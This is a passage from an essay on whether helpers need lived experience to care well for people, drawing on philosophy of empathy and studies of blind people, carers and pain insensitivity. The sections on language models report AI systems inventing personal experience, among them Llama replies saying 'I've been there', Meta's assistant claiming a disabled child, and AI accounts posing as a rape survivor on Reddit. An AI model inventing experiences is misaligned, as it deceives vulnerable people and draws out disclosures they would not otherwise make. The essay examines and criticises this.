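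A better example is Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who designed more humane equipment for handling cattle. Grandin took what she called a "cow's eye view" and tested each design in her imagination, with cattle of different sizes and breeds and in different weather. Her designs were so unusual that animal handlers doubted them even after seeing detailed plans, but Kind reports that the designs worked exactly as Grandin had predicted. Grandin knew enough about what cattle would notice and how they would react to make things better for them, whether or not she knew what being a cow is like. Those who think a good model is enough make a similar claim about caring for people.

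Scaffolding fails when the helper has nothing suitable to build from. Kind accepts that Mary may be unable to imagine red, and that people may be unable to imagine an electric or magnetic sense, though she is not certain. The philosopher Paul Churchland noted that untrained listeners hear a chord as a single sound, while trained musicians can pick out its notes and imagine a new chord from a written description. If colours have a similar hidden structure, Mary might be able to build red from something she already knows. Kind also leaves open whether someone who imagines a new kind of love produces the same feeling she will later have or only a similar one.

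The helper also has to know which parts to use and how much of each. The nurse may know what guilt, relief and exhaustion are like without knowing how they combine in this woman.

### Learning from what people say

Werner (2023), in *Tell me, how does it feel?*, explains why having been through the "same" thing does not solve that problem. She distinguishes atomic states, such as seeing a shade of red, from complex ones, which combine several perceptions, emotions, beliefs and desires. If you have seen a certain red, you know what seeing it is like for anyone with similar eyes in similar light. But suppose that Jack, like Mary, grew up in a black-and-white room. Mary might be thrilled and moved when she leaves hers, while Jack reacts differently. We call both experiences "leaving the room for the first time" because the same thing happened to both people, and the shared name hides how differently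 they felt.

"Moving a husband or wife into residential care" also describes a range of experiences, so moving his wife may have felt very different to the widower from what the woman is facing.

People are not very good at predicting their own reactions either. Maibom suggests that this is partly because they imagine how they ought to react instead of how they would. Werner concludes that someone who correctly imagines her own complex future experience has usually just been lucky. Imagining someone else's experience can be easier, because the other person can describe it. The woman might tell the nurse that she is relieved when her husband falls asleep, then ashamed of being relieved, and that she lies awake listening for the cooker. The nurse has felt relief and shame before, and has lain awake listening for something. She can use the woman's description as a script for combining these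 experiences in her imagination.

Werner calls this empathic scaffolding and thinks it usually gives only partial knowledge. How much the listener learns depends on how well she knows the component feelings, how detailed the description is, and how closely she follows it. A helper who departs from the description, perhaps by adding regret because she would feel it herself, is projecting again.

Despite Paul's argument that being told about a new kind of experience is not enough, people keep trying to learn in this way. Cath, in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, gives the example of readers who buy a veteran's book called *What It Is Like to Go to War*. His solution is to distinguish grades of knowledge:

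- Gold knowledge draws on having had the experience yourself.
- Silver knowledge draws on having had a different but relevantly similar experience.
- Bronze knowledge consists of true beliefs about how the experience feels, without any experience of your own to connect them to.

Testimony alone provides bronze, but it can help someone reach silver by showing them which of their own experiences are relevant and how to adjust them. Cath describes an ambulance officer who has never been to war but has treated traumatic injuries and looked after people in shock. When she reads about combat, she can recognise parts of it.

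The three grades do not show which helper understands the woman best. Cath points out that someone who has only seen a photograph of a room may be able to imagine it better than someone who has been inside but cannot form mental images. The widower has gold knowledge of moving a spouse into care, but at most silver knowledge of what the woman is going through if Werner is right about complex experiences. The nurse may have silver knowledge too, though the widower can probably draw on experiences closer to the woman's.

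If a language model has no experiences, it would have bronze knowledge at best. But bronze knowledge also comes in degrees. Someone who has studied both the fear and the elation of combat knows more about it than someone who has studied only the fear. Cath's example of an expert is Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has never been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans. A model trained on thousands of carers' accounts might similarly know a great deal about what carers feel. Werner argues that fiction can show what someone could feel but is not reliable testimony about what real people did feel, so the model would have to separate the carers' accounts from the novels in its training data.

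### Is it arrogant to try?

Some philosophers object that outsiders should not try to imagine another person's experience. Laurence Thomas says that few things could be more insensitive than a man telling a woman who has been raped that he can imagine how she feels. Iris Marion Young thinks we should start by assuming we cannot see things from another person's perspective, because we will then listen more carefully.

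Kind (2021), in *Bridging the Divide*, agrees that outsiders need to be very cautious but denies that they have to choose between imagining and listening. What people say can correct what we imagine, which probably makes good listeners better imaginers. She also points out that the advice to listen counts against the idea that the gap between people is unbridgeable, since it assumes that outsiders can learn something about another person's experience by listening.

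Kind would not want the nurse to say "I know how you feel", even if it were true. The remark shifts the conversation to the helper's feelings and can seem to deny that the other person's experience is her own. The same applies to the widower.

In an interview that Kind quotes, the philosopher George Yancy says that being white in America is enough to keep someone from understanding what being Black is like. He adds that Black people have had to understand how white people think, while white people can mostly avoid learning about Black people's lives. So people without an experience can learn to understand those who have it when they need to, and many outsiders may fail because they have never had to learn. This gives some support to the view that a good model of the person is enough, but it also suggests that many helpers may never acquire one.

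Trying to gain the experience quickly can work badly. In 2017, chief executives at an Australian charity event wore virtual reality headsets that simulated being homeless. Cath reports that critics called this "tone deaf" and pointed out that the executives knew the simulation was not real and would soon end. Someone who has been homeless could have told them that knowing you can stop changes the experience.

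### What people born blind know about sight

People born blind provide some of the best evidence about what a person can learn without the relevant experience. Philosophers such as John Locke and David Hume concluded that blind people must have very different concepts from sighted people. Some early psychologists went further and said that blind people's words for visual things were meaningless to them.

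Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar verbs were in meaning. They rated about 2,000 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of the verbs described ways of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", and others described ways of giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glow". The researchers also collected ratings from another 266 sighted people online. If blindness changed what the words meant, the blind participants' ratings should have differed from the online group's more than the 22 sighted participants' ratings did.

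The researchers found no detectable difference between blind and sighted people's judgements of the visual verbs. Both groups distinguished a brief look from a long one, a blaze from a glow, and a steady light from a flash. The blind participants also agreed with each other more than the sighted participants did about verbs of touch and sound.

The results for colour are more mixed. In earlier studies described by Marina Bedny and colleagues, blind people on average arranged colours roughly in the usual colour wheel, with orange between red and yellow, but some individuals reproduced the wheel and others departed far from it. *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, in The American Scholar, reports that when one researcher asked her blind participants how they knew so much about colours, they mentioned "chance conversations" about rubies and sunsets. A later study by Bedny's group at Johns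 Hopkins University found that people born blind know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and also understand why, according to the National Eye Institute (2021), so they have learned more than a list of facts.

Other studies have found gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* cites one in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears larger than cows. In another, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when asked to sort them. The second gap may matter more for care. A helper could know that the first night alone is often the worst, and say so if asked, but not think of it while planning the woman's week.

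Sighted people tend to judge that red is heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who had been blind from early in life did too, but less strongly. They may have learned a weaker form of the association through language.

These studies tested whether blind people know how visual words, colours and objects relate to each other, not whether they know what seeing is like. Bedny and colleagues quote the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who observed that we can easily say orange is more like red than blue but can't say anything significant about the experience of orange itself. A blind person could match sighted people on every such test and still lack that experience. Similarly, a helper for the bereaved could know that grief is more like homesickness than fear, and use the word "grief" correctly,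 without ever having grieved.

The studies of blind people show that people can learn a lot about an experience from language when they have related experiences. People born blind have other senses, which may have helped them learn about light. A sound can be brief or continuous, loud or faint, steady or broken, and roughly these differences separate "flash" from "glow". Colour has no such obvious counterpart in hearing or touch, which may be why blind people's knowledge of it varies more. A language model trained only on text would have no senses to compare anything with, and the studies don't show how much something with no experiences at all could learn about feelings.

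### Compassion without shared feeling

A good model of the person can at most give a helper the knowledge that competent care requires. The helper also needs to want what is good for the person, because a swindler may have an excellent model of a lonely widow and use it to cheat her.

In his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that caring well for people does not require empathy, by which he means feeling what they feel. He thinks empathy is a poor moral guide because we feel it most easily for people who are close to us or like us, and more for one person whose face we can see than for thousands we can't. It can also exhaust people whose work exposes them to constant distress. Bloom recommends compassion instead, which does not involve taking on anyone's suffering.

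Suppose the husband wakes at night convinced that a stranger is in the house. A nurse who is fond of him can sit with him, turn on the light and speak calmly. She does not need to feel afraid, and he would probably be worse off if she did. Similarly, a helper who becomes as exhausted and guilty as the woman may be less able to compare care homes for her.

Bloom's argument is a good one against requiring carers to feel what the other person feels, but not really against requiring lived experience. The widower may have faced the decision years ago and feel calm about it now. He could have the compassion Bloom recommends because he remembers how alone he felt, without feeling alone while he talks to the woman. The argument does help the nurse, because it means that going home untroubled doesn't by itself disqualify her.

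### Feelings that stay out of reach

Philosophers who defend imagination and testimony accept that these may not be enough for understanding some experiences. Cath thinks that people may normally need to have a simple experience before they can imagine it. Werner agrees about atomic states, which she thinks include many emotions as well as colours and tastes. If she is right, the limit applies to more than the cases of Mary and the bat. Someone who has never felt the craving of addiction or the flatness of severe depression might be unable to imagine it by combining other experiences.

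Kind could reply that nearly everyone has wanted something they had decided to give up, and that a helper can start from that experience. This might give the helper a fair idea of a mild craving. But a severe craving may be either the same feeling made stronger or a different one, and a helper who has felt only the mild kind would have trouble judging which.

Anyone who thinks a good model is enough must show that competent care doesn't require the missing knowledge. People can often tell a helper enough to act on, as they can with pain, but not when they lack the words. Werner accepts that if someone cannot describe an experience adequately, listeners seem to have no way of learning what it is like. A helper who has felt the same thing might recognise it from a partial description, or know what to ask.

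As his dementia advances, the woman's husband will probably become less able to correct other people's ideas of what he wants, until the fourth step of the theory account depends on his behaviour alone. His wife can draw on what he used to say and enjoy, and the nurse on how other residents have behaved, but neither will be able to check a prediction by asking him. No helper will remember having advanced dementia. If competent care required that memory, nobody could care for him competently, which is very hard to believe of a home where he eats well, sleeps through the night and is seldom frightened.

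A defender of lived experience could still make the weaker claim that even the best care he gets is worse than it would be if someone did remember. That claim can't be tested in his case, because there is nobody to compare the nurse with, but it can be tested in bereavement and addiction, since some helpers have been through them and others have not.

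## The case that shared experience matters to the person being helped

Suppose the nurse understands the woman as well as the widower does and gives equally good advice. The woman might still rather talk to the widower, and she need not be mistaken. Some people think a helper's lived experience is part of what the helper gives, regardless of what it adds to skill. They can agree that the nurse is competent, but they have to explain what else the woman would get from the widower.

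### Being understood as a good in itself

One answer is that he would understand her. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (2022), the philosopher Olivia Bailey argues that people have a deep need for what she calls humane understanding, a direct grasp of why another person's emotion makes sense. Empathy provides this understanding. She defines it as imagining a situation from someone else's perspective and feeling something as you do so.

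Emotions make a situation look a certain way. A dog looks dangerous to someone who is afraid of it. She may know that her fear is exaggerated, but she can't be afraid of the dog without seeing something frightening about it. The same applies to feelings we have on other people's behalf. If the nurse imagines having made the woman's promise and feels a pang of guilt herself, moving the husband will briefly look to her like something to feel guilty about. She may still think the woman has done nothing wrong, but she has seen for herself why the guilt makes sense. A helper who knew only that carers often feel guilty could predict the woman's guilt without seeing why it makes sense.

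Bailey thinks this understanding is good for the person who receives it, apart from anything it leads to. On this view, empathy is itself a way of caring for someone, as well as a cause of other caring acts. Bloom's complaints that empathy is biased and exhausting are mostly about how well it guides action, so Bailey could accept many of them.

Her argument doesn't require the helper to have lived through the same thing. The understanding comes from imagination, so the nurse can have it too. The widower might lack it if he projects his own guilt onto the woman he is helping, though she may still go home feeling understood.

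His advantage may be that he can easily show her he understands. Someone who feels alone with a shameful thought needs to know that another person can make sense of it, and "I felt that too" is quick evidence. The nurse would have to show it through what she asks and remembers, which could take several visits.

### Thick and thin empathy

The cognitive scientist Molly Crockett distinguishes "thin" from "thick" empathy. The Association for Psychological Science explains the distinction by what the one offering empathy gives up or risks. A friend who sits with you through a difficult conversation gives you time, attention and emotional energy, and makes herself vulnerable. A chatbot's empathy is thin because it can produce similar words without giving up or risking anything.

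Lived experience seems to matter most because helpers can make themselves vulnerable by sharing it. Suppose the widower admits that he slept well the night after his wife moved out, and was ashamed of it. The woman could think less of him for that. If she then admits to something similar, each has trusted the other with a secret. The nurse can tell her that many spouses feel relieved, which conveys much the same fact, but the nurse risks nothing by saying so.

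However, the nurse could also make herself vulnerable by admitting that she once lost her temper with a patient who kept asking to go home. That might comfort a woman who has shouted at her husband. Shared vulnerability is therefore a reason to prefer helpers who open up. The widower's advantage is that he has more to disclose that bears on the woman's decision, and no professional reason to keep it to himself.

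*The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, in the Hastings Center Report, argues that good encounters between clinicians and patients depend on recognition, an idea from the philosopher Hegel in which each side acknowledges the other as a person. According to the paper, patients can justifiably expect this recognition to be mutual, and encounters with chatbots lack it. But a doctor who has never had the patient's illness can offer it, so the argument, like Crockett's distinction, separates people from chatbots more clearly than it separates the widower from the nurse.

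### Empathy as a sign of commitment

If the widower spends an evening with the woman, she also learns that he will probably answer the phone if she rings next month. The psychologist Anat Perry argues in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) that genuine human empathy changes how close people expect to be to each other and how much commitment they expect in future. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy builds a relationship you can turn to when you need help later.

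Perry's argument relies on costly signals, which are actions that are hard to fake because they require effort or sacrifice. Anyone can send a kind message, but few people will give up an evening for someone they mean to avoid afterwards. When expressing empathy takes little effort or is automated, recipients have less evidence that the sender cares. This could explain why people think less of a sympathetic message if they believe an AI edited it.

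Perry's conference talk *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026) reports experiments that varied how much effort went into telling a story and into responding to it. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. These experiments concern what people infer from effort. Showing that the inference is sound would also require checking whether helpers who make more effort are more likely to come back.

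Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, criticise an earlier version of the argument, in which Perry held that empathy shows the recipient's importance because it is demanding and limited. They cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic, and more likely to hug someone from another social group. Tagesson and Stenseke doubt that the people hugged would think the hug less genuine if they knew the reason for it. They are probably right, and the example counts against the idea that empathy has to be scarce, but less against the idea that it has to involve some burden or risk, since anyone who hugs a stranger risks a rebuff.

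Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine an AI that is tuned to one person and treats that person as more important than anyone else. Such a system might well be available to the woman next month. But she would know that from her subscription terms, and nothing the system wrote to her would make its availability more likely.

Another of their objections, which is harder to answer, is that a parent's empathy is valuable to a child whether or not the child believes in it, and that therapy could help many people who distrust psychologists. So the value of empathy can't lie only in how the recipient regards it. Perry could agree and say that signalling is one of several things empathy does.

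The argument from commitment is an indirect defence of lived experience. Suppose a nurse visits a widow every Thursday because the clinic pays her to. The widow can rely on those visits, but they are weak evidence of how much she matters to the nurse. A visit from a widower who has no such duty is stronger evidence, but so is a visit from a neighbour who has never married. Shared experience may have led the widower to visit, but the visit itself is the widow's evidence that she matters to him.

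### The reply that what matters is whether people are helped

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron, Bloom and a colleague (2024), examines how an AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, and when they help or do damage. It does not debate whether an AI can really have empathy. The paper argues that human lives could go better if AI helps more people feel heard and cared for.

They give some reasons to think this can happen even when people know the empathy is simulated. Viewers get absorbed in television characters they know are fictional. People often disclose more to a virtual agent than to a person because they worry less about being judged. In one study, people felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in another person. One carer in the London interviews valued talking to another carer because she did not have to hold back. Someone else might not hold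 back with a chatbot because it will never meet her sister.

In an interview with Nautilus, Bloom gives the example of an 80-year-old with dementia who has no visitors and is not easy to talk to. The woman's husband could one day be in that position. If nobody else would talk to him, it would be odd to withhold a chatbot because its empathy is limited.

The reply does not settle the disagreement with Bailey, because they differ over what counts as helping. Suppose the woman found out a year later that the widower had been bored all evening and had only pretended to follow what she was saying. She would be upset, and Inzlicht and colleagues could count that as a harm. Bailey could add that she had already missed out on something during the evening, even though she felt fine at the time. If being understood is part of what is good for her, a helper who only makes her feel understood has not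 given her everything she needed.

Inzlicht and colleagues concede some of this. They say recipients may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them in particular, but they leave this as an open question for experiments. They also warn that people who get used to tireless sympathy may come to find their friends' sympathy disappointing. Inzlicht and Crockett have since discussed their disagreement on a 2026 podcast episode, *What's Wrong with AI*.

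### What carers' stories do

Looking at how people offer shared experience makes it easier to judge what it gives the person being helped. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied 500 replies from each of two online communities for people affected by dementia, Reddit's r/Alzheimers and the Alzheimer's Association's ALZConnected. They looked for personal narratives, in which the writer drew on their own or their family's experience to support someone else, and grouped them into seven types by the purpose each served in the reply.

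The table gives their counts and paraphrased examples. Its last column adds a judgement about whose experience has to be real for the story to serve its purpose.

| Type of narrative | Replies out of 1,000 | Example | Whose experience has to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care navigation | 257 | While moving a father into memory care, the writer learned to ask about staffing and medication | Nobody's, if the questions are good |
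| Grief and emotional survival | 193 | The writer was already grieving for a mother who was still alive | The writer's |
| Advice through experience | 182 | A pill organiser helped a family keep track of doses | Somebody's |
| Shared experience | 160 | The writer went through something similar with a mother and felt overwhelmed at first | The writer's |
| Normalisation and identity repair | 66 | The writer felt guilty about choosing memory care, then realised that needing help was not failure | Somebody's, ideally the writer's |
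| Boundary setting | 58 | The writer accepted that one person could not do everything, and brought in help | Somebody's, ideally the writer's |
| Warning | 47 | A family turned off the stove, but the mother found another way to use it | Somebody's |

A reply could contain more than one type, so the counts can't be added up into a share of all replies.

The most common type of help depends least on whether the story is true. A good list of questions to ask a care home would still be good if the writer had never had a father in one. The woman could use it that same afternoon at the home her husband might move into.

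Warnings and practical tips are different, because the story is also evidence. If nobody's mother ever got round a disconnected stove, a carer who reads that one did will misjudge the risk. But the story doesn't have to be about the writer's own mother. The same warning would be as useful if the nurse passed it on from a family she has worked with.

Stories about guilt and limits are also partly evidence that decent people have felt this way and chosen memory care. The nurse can report that too, but it may count for more from someone speaking of himself. Writers who confess to guilt show that they are willing to be seen as people who made that choice, and a carer who fears being judged may find this more convincing than a statistic.

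Stories of grief and shared experience depend most on who wrote them. Goel and colleagues think these stories offer solidarity and companionship, and make the person who asked feel less alone. If the writer made the story up, the reader is as alone as before, even if she feels less so. Goel and colleagues agree that being understood by someone who has been there depends on that person's actual history, but they think an AI might partly support companionship through grief.

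The researchers inferred these purposes from the replies and did not ask carers whether the stories had helped. The study shows how experienced carers try to support each other, but trials are needed to find out whether people do better with such support.

### When language models imitate carers

Goel and colleagues also instructed three language models to answer posts from the same communities as a peer would. They used small or older models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma-1.5-4b-it, which was built for medical use. Much more capable models existed by the time the study appeared, and they may behave differently.

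The models wrote about themselves less than the human carers did. First-person singular words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the words in human replies, compared with 1.7% for Llama, 0.9% for MedGemma and 0.2% for GPT-4o-mini. The carers also used about two and a half times as much language about the past, while the models used "you" twice as often and about four times as many anxiety-related words.

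The researchers then coded 637 of the models' replies by hand. All three models were good at responding to the emotional side of the carers' stories. Their replies reassured people who felt guilty and told them that their reactions made sense. The models were worse at anything that needed detail. One reply praised the reader's "instincts to protect her from potential scams", where a carer might describe how someone had tricked her own mother out of money. Another told the reader that it was fine to seek support, but a carer might explain how she came to accept outside help.

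GPT-4o-mini's replies mostly referred to carers in general, with phrases such as "many caregivers share these feelings". MedGemma's replies came closest to reflecting back what the person had written. Llama's replies sounded most like a peer's, and sometimes included lines such as "I've been in similar situations" and "I've been there too", although Llama has never cared for anyone. Some replies used the subtler "many caregivers have shared with me", which suggests that carers had been confiding in the model.

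Instructing an AI system to sound like a peer invites false claims of experience, because peers write things like "I've been there." Goel and colleagues recommend that AI systems validate people's feelings without claiming experience, and make clear where any statement about other carers comes from. They also suggest that a system could help carers find real stories, with the writers' consent, and should direct people to human peers when they need someone who has lived through it. This seems about right, given the sorting in the table. A model can't honestly write replies that depend on having had the experience itself, though it can honestly pass on a true warning about a stove because the warning comes from somebody's experience.

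### Invented experience in real conversations

Language models have also made such claims outside laboratory tests. In 2024 a parent asked a Facebook group in New York about schools, and Meta's AI assistant replied that it had a gifted and disabled child in the city's school system. When members challenged it, the assistant apologised and said it had no experiences or children.

In the other well-known case, researchers at the University of Zurich arranged the deception. They ran AI-controlled accounts in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, to see how persuasive the comments would be. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's members learned in 2025 that a language model had written the comments.

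Companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, are a more ambiguous example. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), some users said they felt understood because their AI companions' made-up life experiences resembled their own, even though these users knew they were talking to an AI.

Invented experience can do harm even if the advice that comes with it is sound, because it gives false evidence about what carers go through and can lead people to reveal more than they otherwise would. Goel and colleagues cite research in which a single personal disclosure by a chatbot drew deeper disclosures from users in return. The exchange between the woman and the widower is fair because each learns something private about the other, but it would be one-sided if he had invented his story.

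Human helpers can also lie about their past, and the woman would have the same complaint about them. But a human impostor has to keep up the story with one person at a time, while a language model can invent a past to suit each person who writes to it.

Disclosure rules address part of the problem. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. California requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable user could mistake it for a human. These labels address deception like that on Reddit, where readers thought the writers were people. They would have made little difference on Facebook, where the comment appeared under the name Meta AI. A rule to prevent claims like that one would have to cover what a labelled system may state about itself, as the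 recommendations by Goel and colleagues do.

### The placebo comparison

Benefits that depend on a false belief are a familiar problem in medicine. A placebo has no active ingredient but can help because the patient expects it to. If a doctor calls a sugar pill a painkiller, the patient may feel better, but she agreed to take it because the doctor lied to her.

Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, regards AI empathy as a blend of what many humans have written. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), he suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy.

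The comparison fits invented experience closely. Suppose the woman sleeps better because she believes that Peter, a language model that writes to her every night, is a man who also moved his wife into care. Her better sleep is a real benefit, but she never agreed to get it this way, and she may count on Peter for things he can't do, such as coming to the funeral. If she finds out, she may lose the comfort, and perhaps some of her trust in the next real widower who writes to her.

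Inzlicht and colleagues are much keener on empathic AI than Thornton is, but they agree about cases like this. They call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy such systems without transparency, and unethical for a technology to depend on people's naivety. So the dispute is about AI that people know to be AI.

Placebos can also work without deception. *Open-Label Placebo Is Effective for Chronic Back Pain* (2024) summarises a randomised trial in which patients with chronic back pain had less pain after receiving a placebo, even though they knew it was one. If openly labelled AI comforts people in a similar way, the objection based on deception is much weaker.

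However, labelling a chatbot may not correct every false belief about it. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026) that a chatbot built to sound empathetic leads people to believe that it understands them and wants what is good for them. Someone can know that a machine wrote the words and still believe this. If Véliz is right that this belief is false, a labelled chatbot may be less like an open placebo than it seems, because the patients in the trial knew the one fact that mattered about their injection.

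What the person wants also matters. The back-pain patients wanted less pain, and they got it. If the woman wants to calm down enough to sleep, a labelled chatbot might likewise give her all she wants. But if she wants someone to understand why she feels guilty, feeling calmer doesn't give her that, even if the chatbot is labelled.

The comparison with a harmless pill may also be too generous. Goel and colleagues cite a study of AI designed to seek a relationship with its users, partly by simulating emotion and claiming lived experience. Over time, people enjoyed it less but grew more attached to it.

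Peter's story would still have a problem even if it were clearly labeled. If the woman believes it despite the label, the model has deceived her. If she reads it as fiction, it may still comfort her, as fiction about grief comforts many people, but she could not take Peter's recovery as evidence that her own guilt will fade.

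## Whether having been there improves understanding and concern

The widower might understand the woman better than the nurse does, or feel more concern for her, or merely give her the impression that he does. In 2010 the psychologist Sara Hodges and colleagues measured all three. They showed videotapes of 20 new mothers to 60 other women, of whom 20 had never had a child, 20 were pregnant with their first and 20 had just given birth to their first. The mothers on the tapes then saw how the viewers had responded to them.

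Viewers whose experience was closer to the mothers' expressed more concern, and the mothers perceived more empathy in their responses. But these viewers were no more accurate about what the mothers had thought and felt. Viewers who had just given birth also projected their own experiences onto the women they watched.

So a warm response from another new mother was probably a sign of concern, but probably not a sign that she had read the mother correctly. This roughly fits the view that shared experience matters mainly to the person being helped, though it also suggests that experience gives helpers a motive. However, Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) point out in *Different faces of empathy* that the sample was fairly small and that Hodges and colleagues had not set criteria for accuracy in advance. With 20 women in each group, only a large difference in accuracy would have been likely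 to show up.

### Feeling that you understand

Experience seems to make people feel that they understand. Gerace, Day and colleagues (2015), in *Perspective Taking and Empathy*, asked 154 volunteers to take the perspective of someone in one of four difficult situations with other people. Volunteers who had been in a similar situation found this easier, which helped explain why they also thought they had understood the person more accurately.

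The simulation account would predict that people with relevant memories can more easily imagine what someone else feels, since they have more to simulate with. But if the widower easily imagines what the woman feels, he may be remembering what he felt himself.

Most people expect experience to help. In two of the four studies by Israelashvili and colleagues, 76.8% and 81.4% of participants said that someone who has had a similar experience understands another person's emotions more accurately. The researchers had expected the same.

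They tested it on 803 American adults, recruited online. Each participant:

1. watched four videos, in most of which a young woman spent two or three minutes describing something upsetting from her own life, such as a parent's illness or signs that her partner was cheating
2. rated how strongly she felt each of ten emotions, including anger, worry and guilt, from 0 to 6
3. rated how familiar they were with that kind of experience

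The women had rated their own emotions on the same scales, and participants scored higher for accuracy the closer they came to those ratings.

In all four studies, participants with more similar experience were less accurate. The pooled association was −0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to −0.26. A participant whose experience was one standard deviation more similar than average scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on accuracy. Telling participants to imagine the woman's feelings, or to imagine themselves in her place, made no overall difference to their accuracy.

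One reason may be that the videos upset people who had been through something similar. In the fourth study, the association between similar experience and accuracy was −0.32. Participants with similar experience felt more distress, which accounted for −0.19. They also felt more concern, which went with slightly better accuracy and accounted for +0.06. The remaining −0.19 had some other source. Israelashvili and colleagues suggest that similar experience could help people who manage not to relive their distress. They may be right, but distress doesn't explain the whole association, so a widower who stays calm might still be at a disadvantage.

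Projection could account for some of the remainder. In the second study, half the participants rated how they would feel in the woman's situation before rating how she felt, and they were less accurate than those who rated the woman first. Because the researchers controlled the order, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the main result, which relied on asking people about their pasts.

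There are other reasons to be careful with the main result. Average familiarity in the four studies ranged from 1.9 to 2.9 on the 0-to-6 scale, so most participants had been through something only loosely similar. The first two studies also counted things that had happened to someone the participant knew, although Israelashvili and colleagues asked only about first-hand experience in the other two and found the same pattern. Finally, people who choose high numbers on every scale would report both more familiarity and stronger emotions in the women, and could look inaccurate for that reason alone.

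A smaller experiment avoids the last problem. Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding*, showed 77 women aged 18 to 25 a single video, just under five minutes long, of a woman telling an emotional story from her past. The viewers moved a slider to show how positive or negative she felt from moment to moment. Accuracy was how well the slider's rises and falls matched the speaker's own ratings, so a habit of choosing high numbers would not have mattered. The 31 viewers who had had a similar experience were less accurate than the 41 who had not. (The rest had no usable data.)

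The viewers then retold the story as if it had happened to them, and the researchers checked the retellings against a list of 66 facts. Viewers with similar experience got about three fewer facts right. Kang and colleagues suggest that these viewers' own memories may have drawn their attention away from the story. Viewers who usually pay close attention to the present moment judged the speaker's feelings better, but only if they had no similar experience.

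The study used only one story, and the statistical evidence for both differences was modest. Only one viewer said she had had the same experience as the speaker, so the study shows little about people whose experience closely matches the speaker's. Even so, the lost facts matter for care, because a helper who confuses the woman's story with his own might forget that her daughter lives abroad and suggest Sunday visits from her.

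### Strangers on a screen

The viewers watched a stranger on video for a few minutes and could not ask her questions or find out whether they had misread her. Kang and colleagues cite research by Tal Eyal and colleagues in which asking people directly about their views improved accuracy, while trying to imagine those views did not. The widower has a whole evening with the woman, and she can tell him when he is wrong. His experience might also help him think of good questions, which the viewers had no chance to ask.

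Nearly all the speakers were young women describing bad experiences. Israelashvili and colleagues do not expect the same result for happy experiences, because they are less likely to upset the listener.

The experiments also treated the speaker's own report as the truth about her feelings. In the first study by Israelashvili and colleagues, the women rated their emotions about a year after the filming, when they may have remembered them differently. A viewer who had been through a similar break-up might notice anger that the speaker had not yet admitted to herself, and the scoring would count this as a mistake. The researchers reply that a person's own account of how she felt may matter more than any outside standard. For a helper who has to act on what the woman wants, this seems mostly right. The objection does not apply to the facts that viewers forgot in the experiment by Kang and colleagues,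 because the researchers checked those against the recording.

### People who have never felt pain

Everyone in the studies so far had presumably felt anger, worry and guilt at some time. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain (congenital insensitivity to pain). If people must have had a feeling to recognise it in someone else, those born with this condition should have trouble recognising other people's pain.

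In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger and colleagues (2006) compared patients who have congenital insensitivity to pain with other people. The patients gave similar ratings to pain in situations described in words, and they saw pain in faces about as readily. But when they watched videos of painful events in which nobody showed or voiced pain, they rated the pain lower than the comparison group did, their ratings varied more, and they were less disturbed by what they saw.

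The patients' judgements depended a good deal on their emotional empathy, but the comparison group's did not. When there is no facial expression to read, people who have felt pain can apparently use their memory of it, while people who have not must rely on a general readiness to be moved by others' suffering, which varies from person to person.

In 2009 Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients who cannot feel physical pain and 13 other people as they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain* that two regions scientists associate with pain, the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, were active in both groups. Since the patients had never felt physical pain, activity in these regions does not show that an observer is simulating the other person's pain. The researchers think it may reflect how unpleasant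 the sight is. Grief and social exclusion activate the same regions, and Jarrett suggests that the patients may have drawn on emotional pain to understand physical pain.

The patients knew which situations hurt and could see when someone was in pain, which gives some support to the view that a good model is enough. But they underrated some injuries, which gives some support to the view that lived experience matters. A nurse with the condition might do well with a patient who winces, but give too little pain relief to one who lies still and says nothing. The woman's husband could become such a patient when he can no longer describe what he feels.

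Like the studies of people born blind, these experiments don't test a helper with no feelings at all, because the patients lacked only one.

A study of blind and partially sighted people also found that a missing experience matters only in some situations. Landmann, Krahmer and Böckler (2023), in *Social Understanding beyond the Familiar*, played short stories to 29 people with impaired vision and 27 with normal vision. The narrators were either sighted or visually impaired, and the stories were either neutral or about something bad. After each story, listeners said how they felt and answered a question about what the narrator thought or what had happened.

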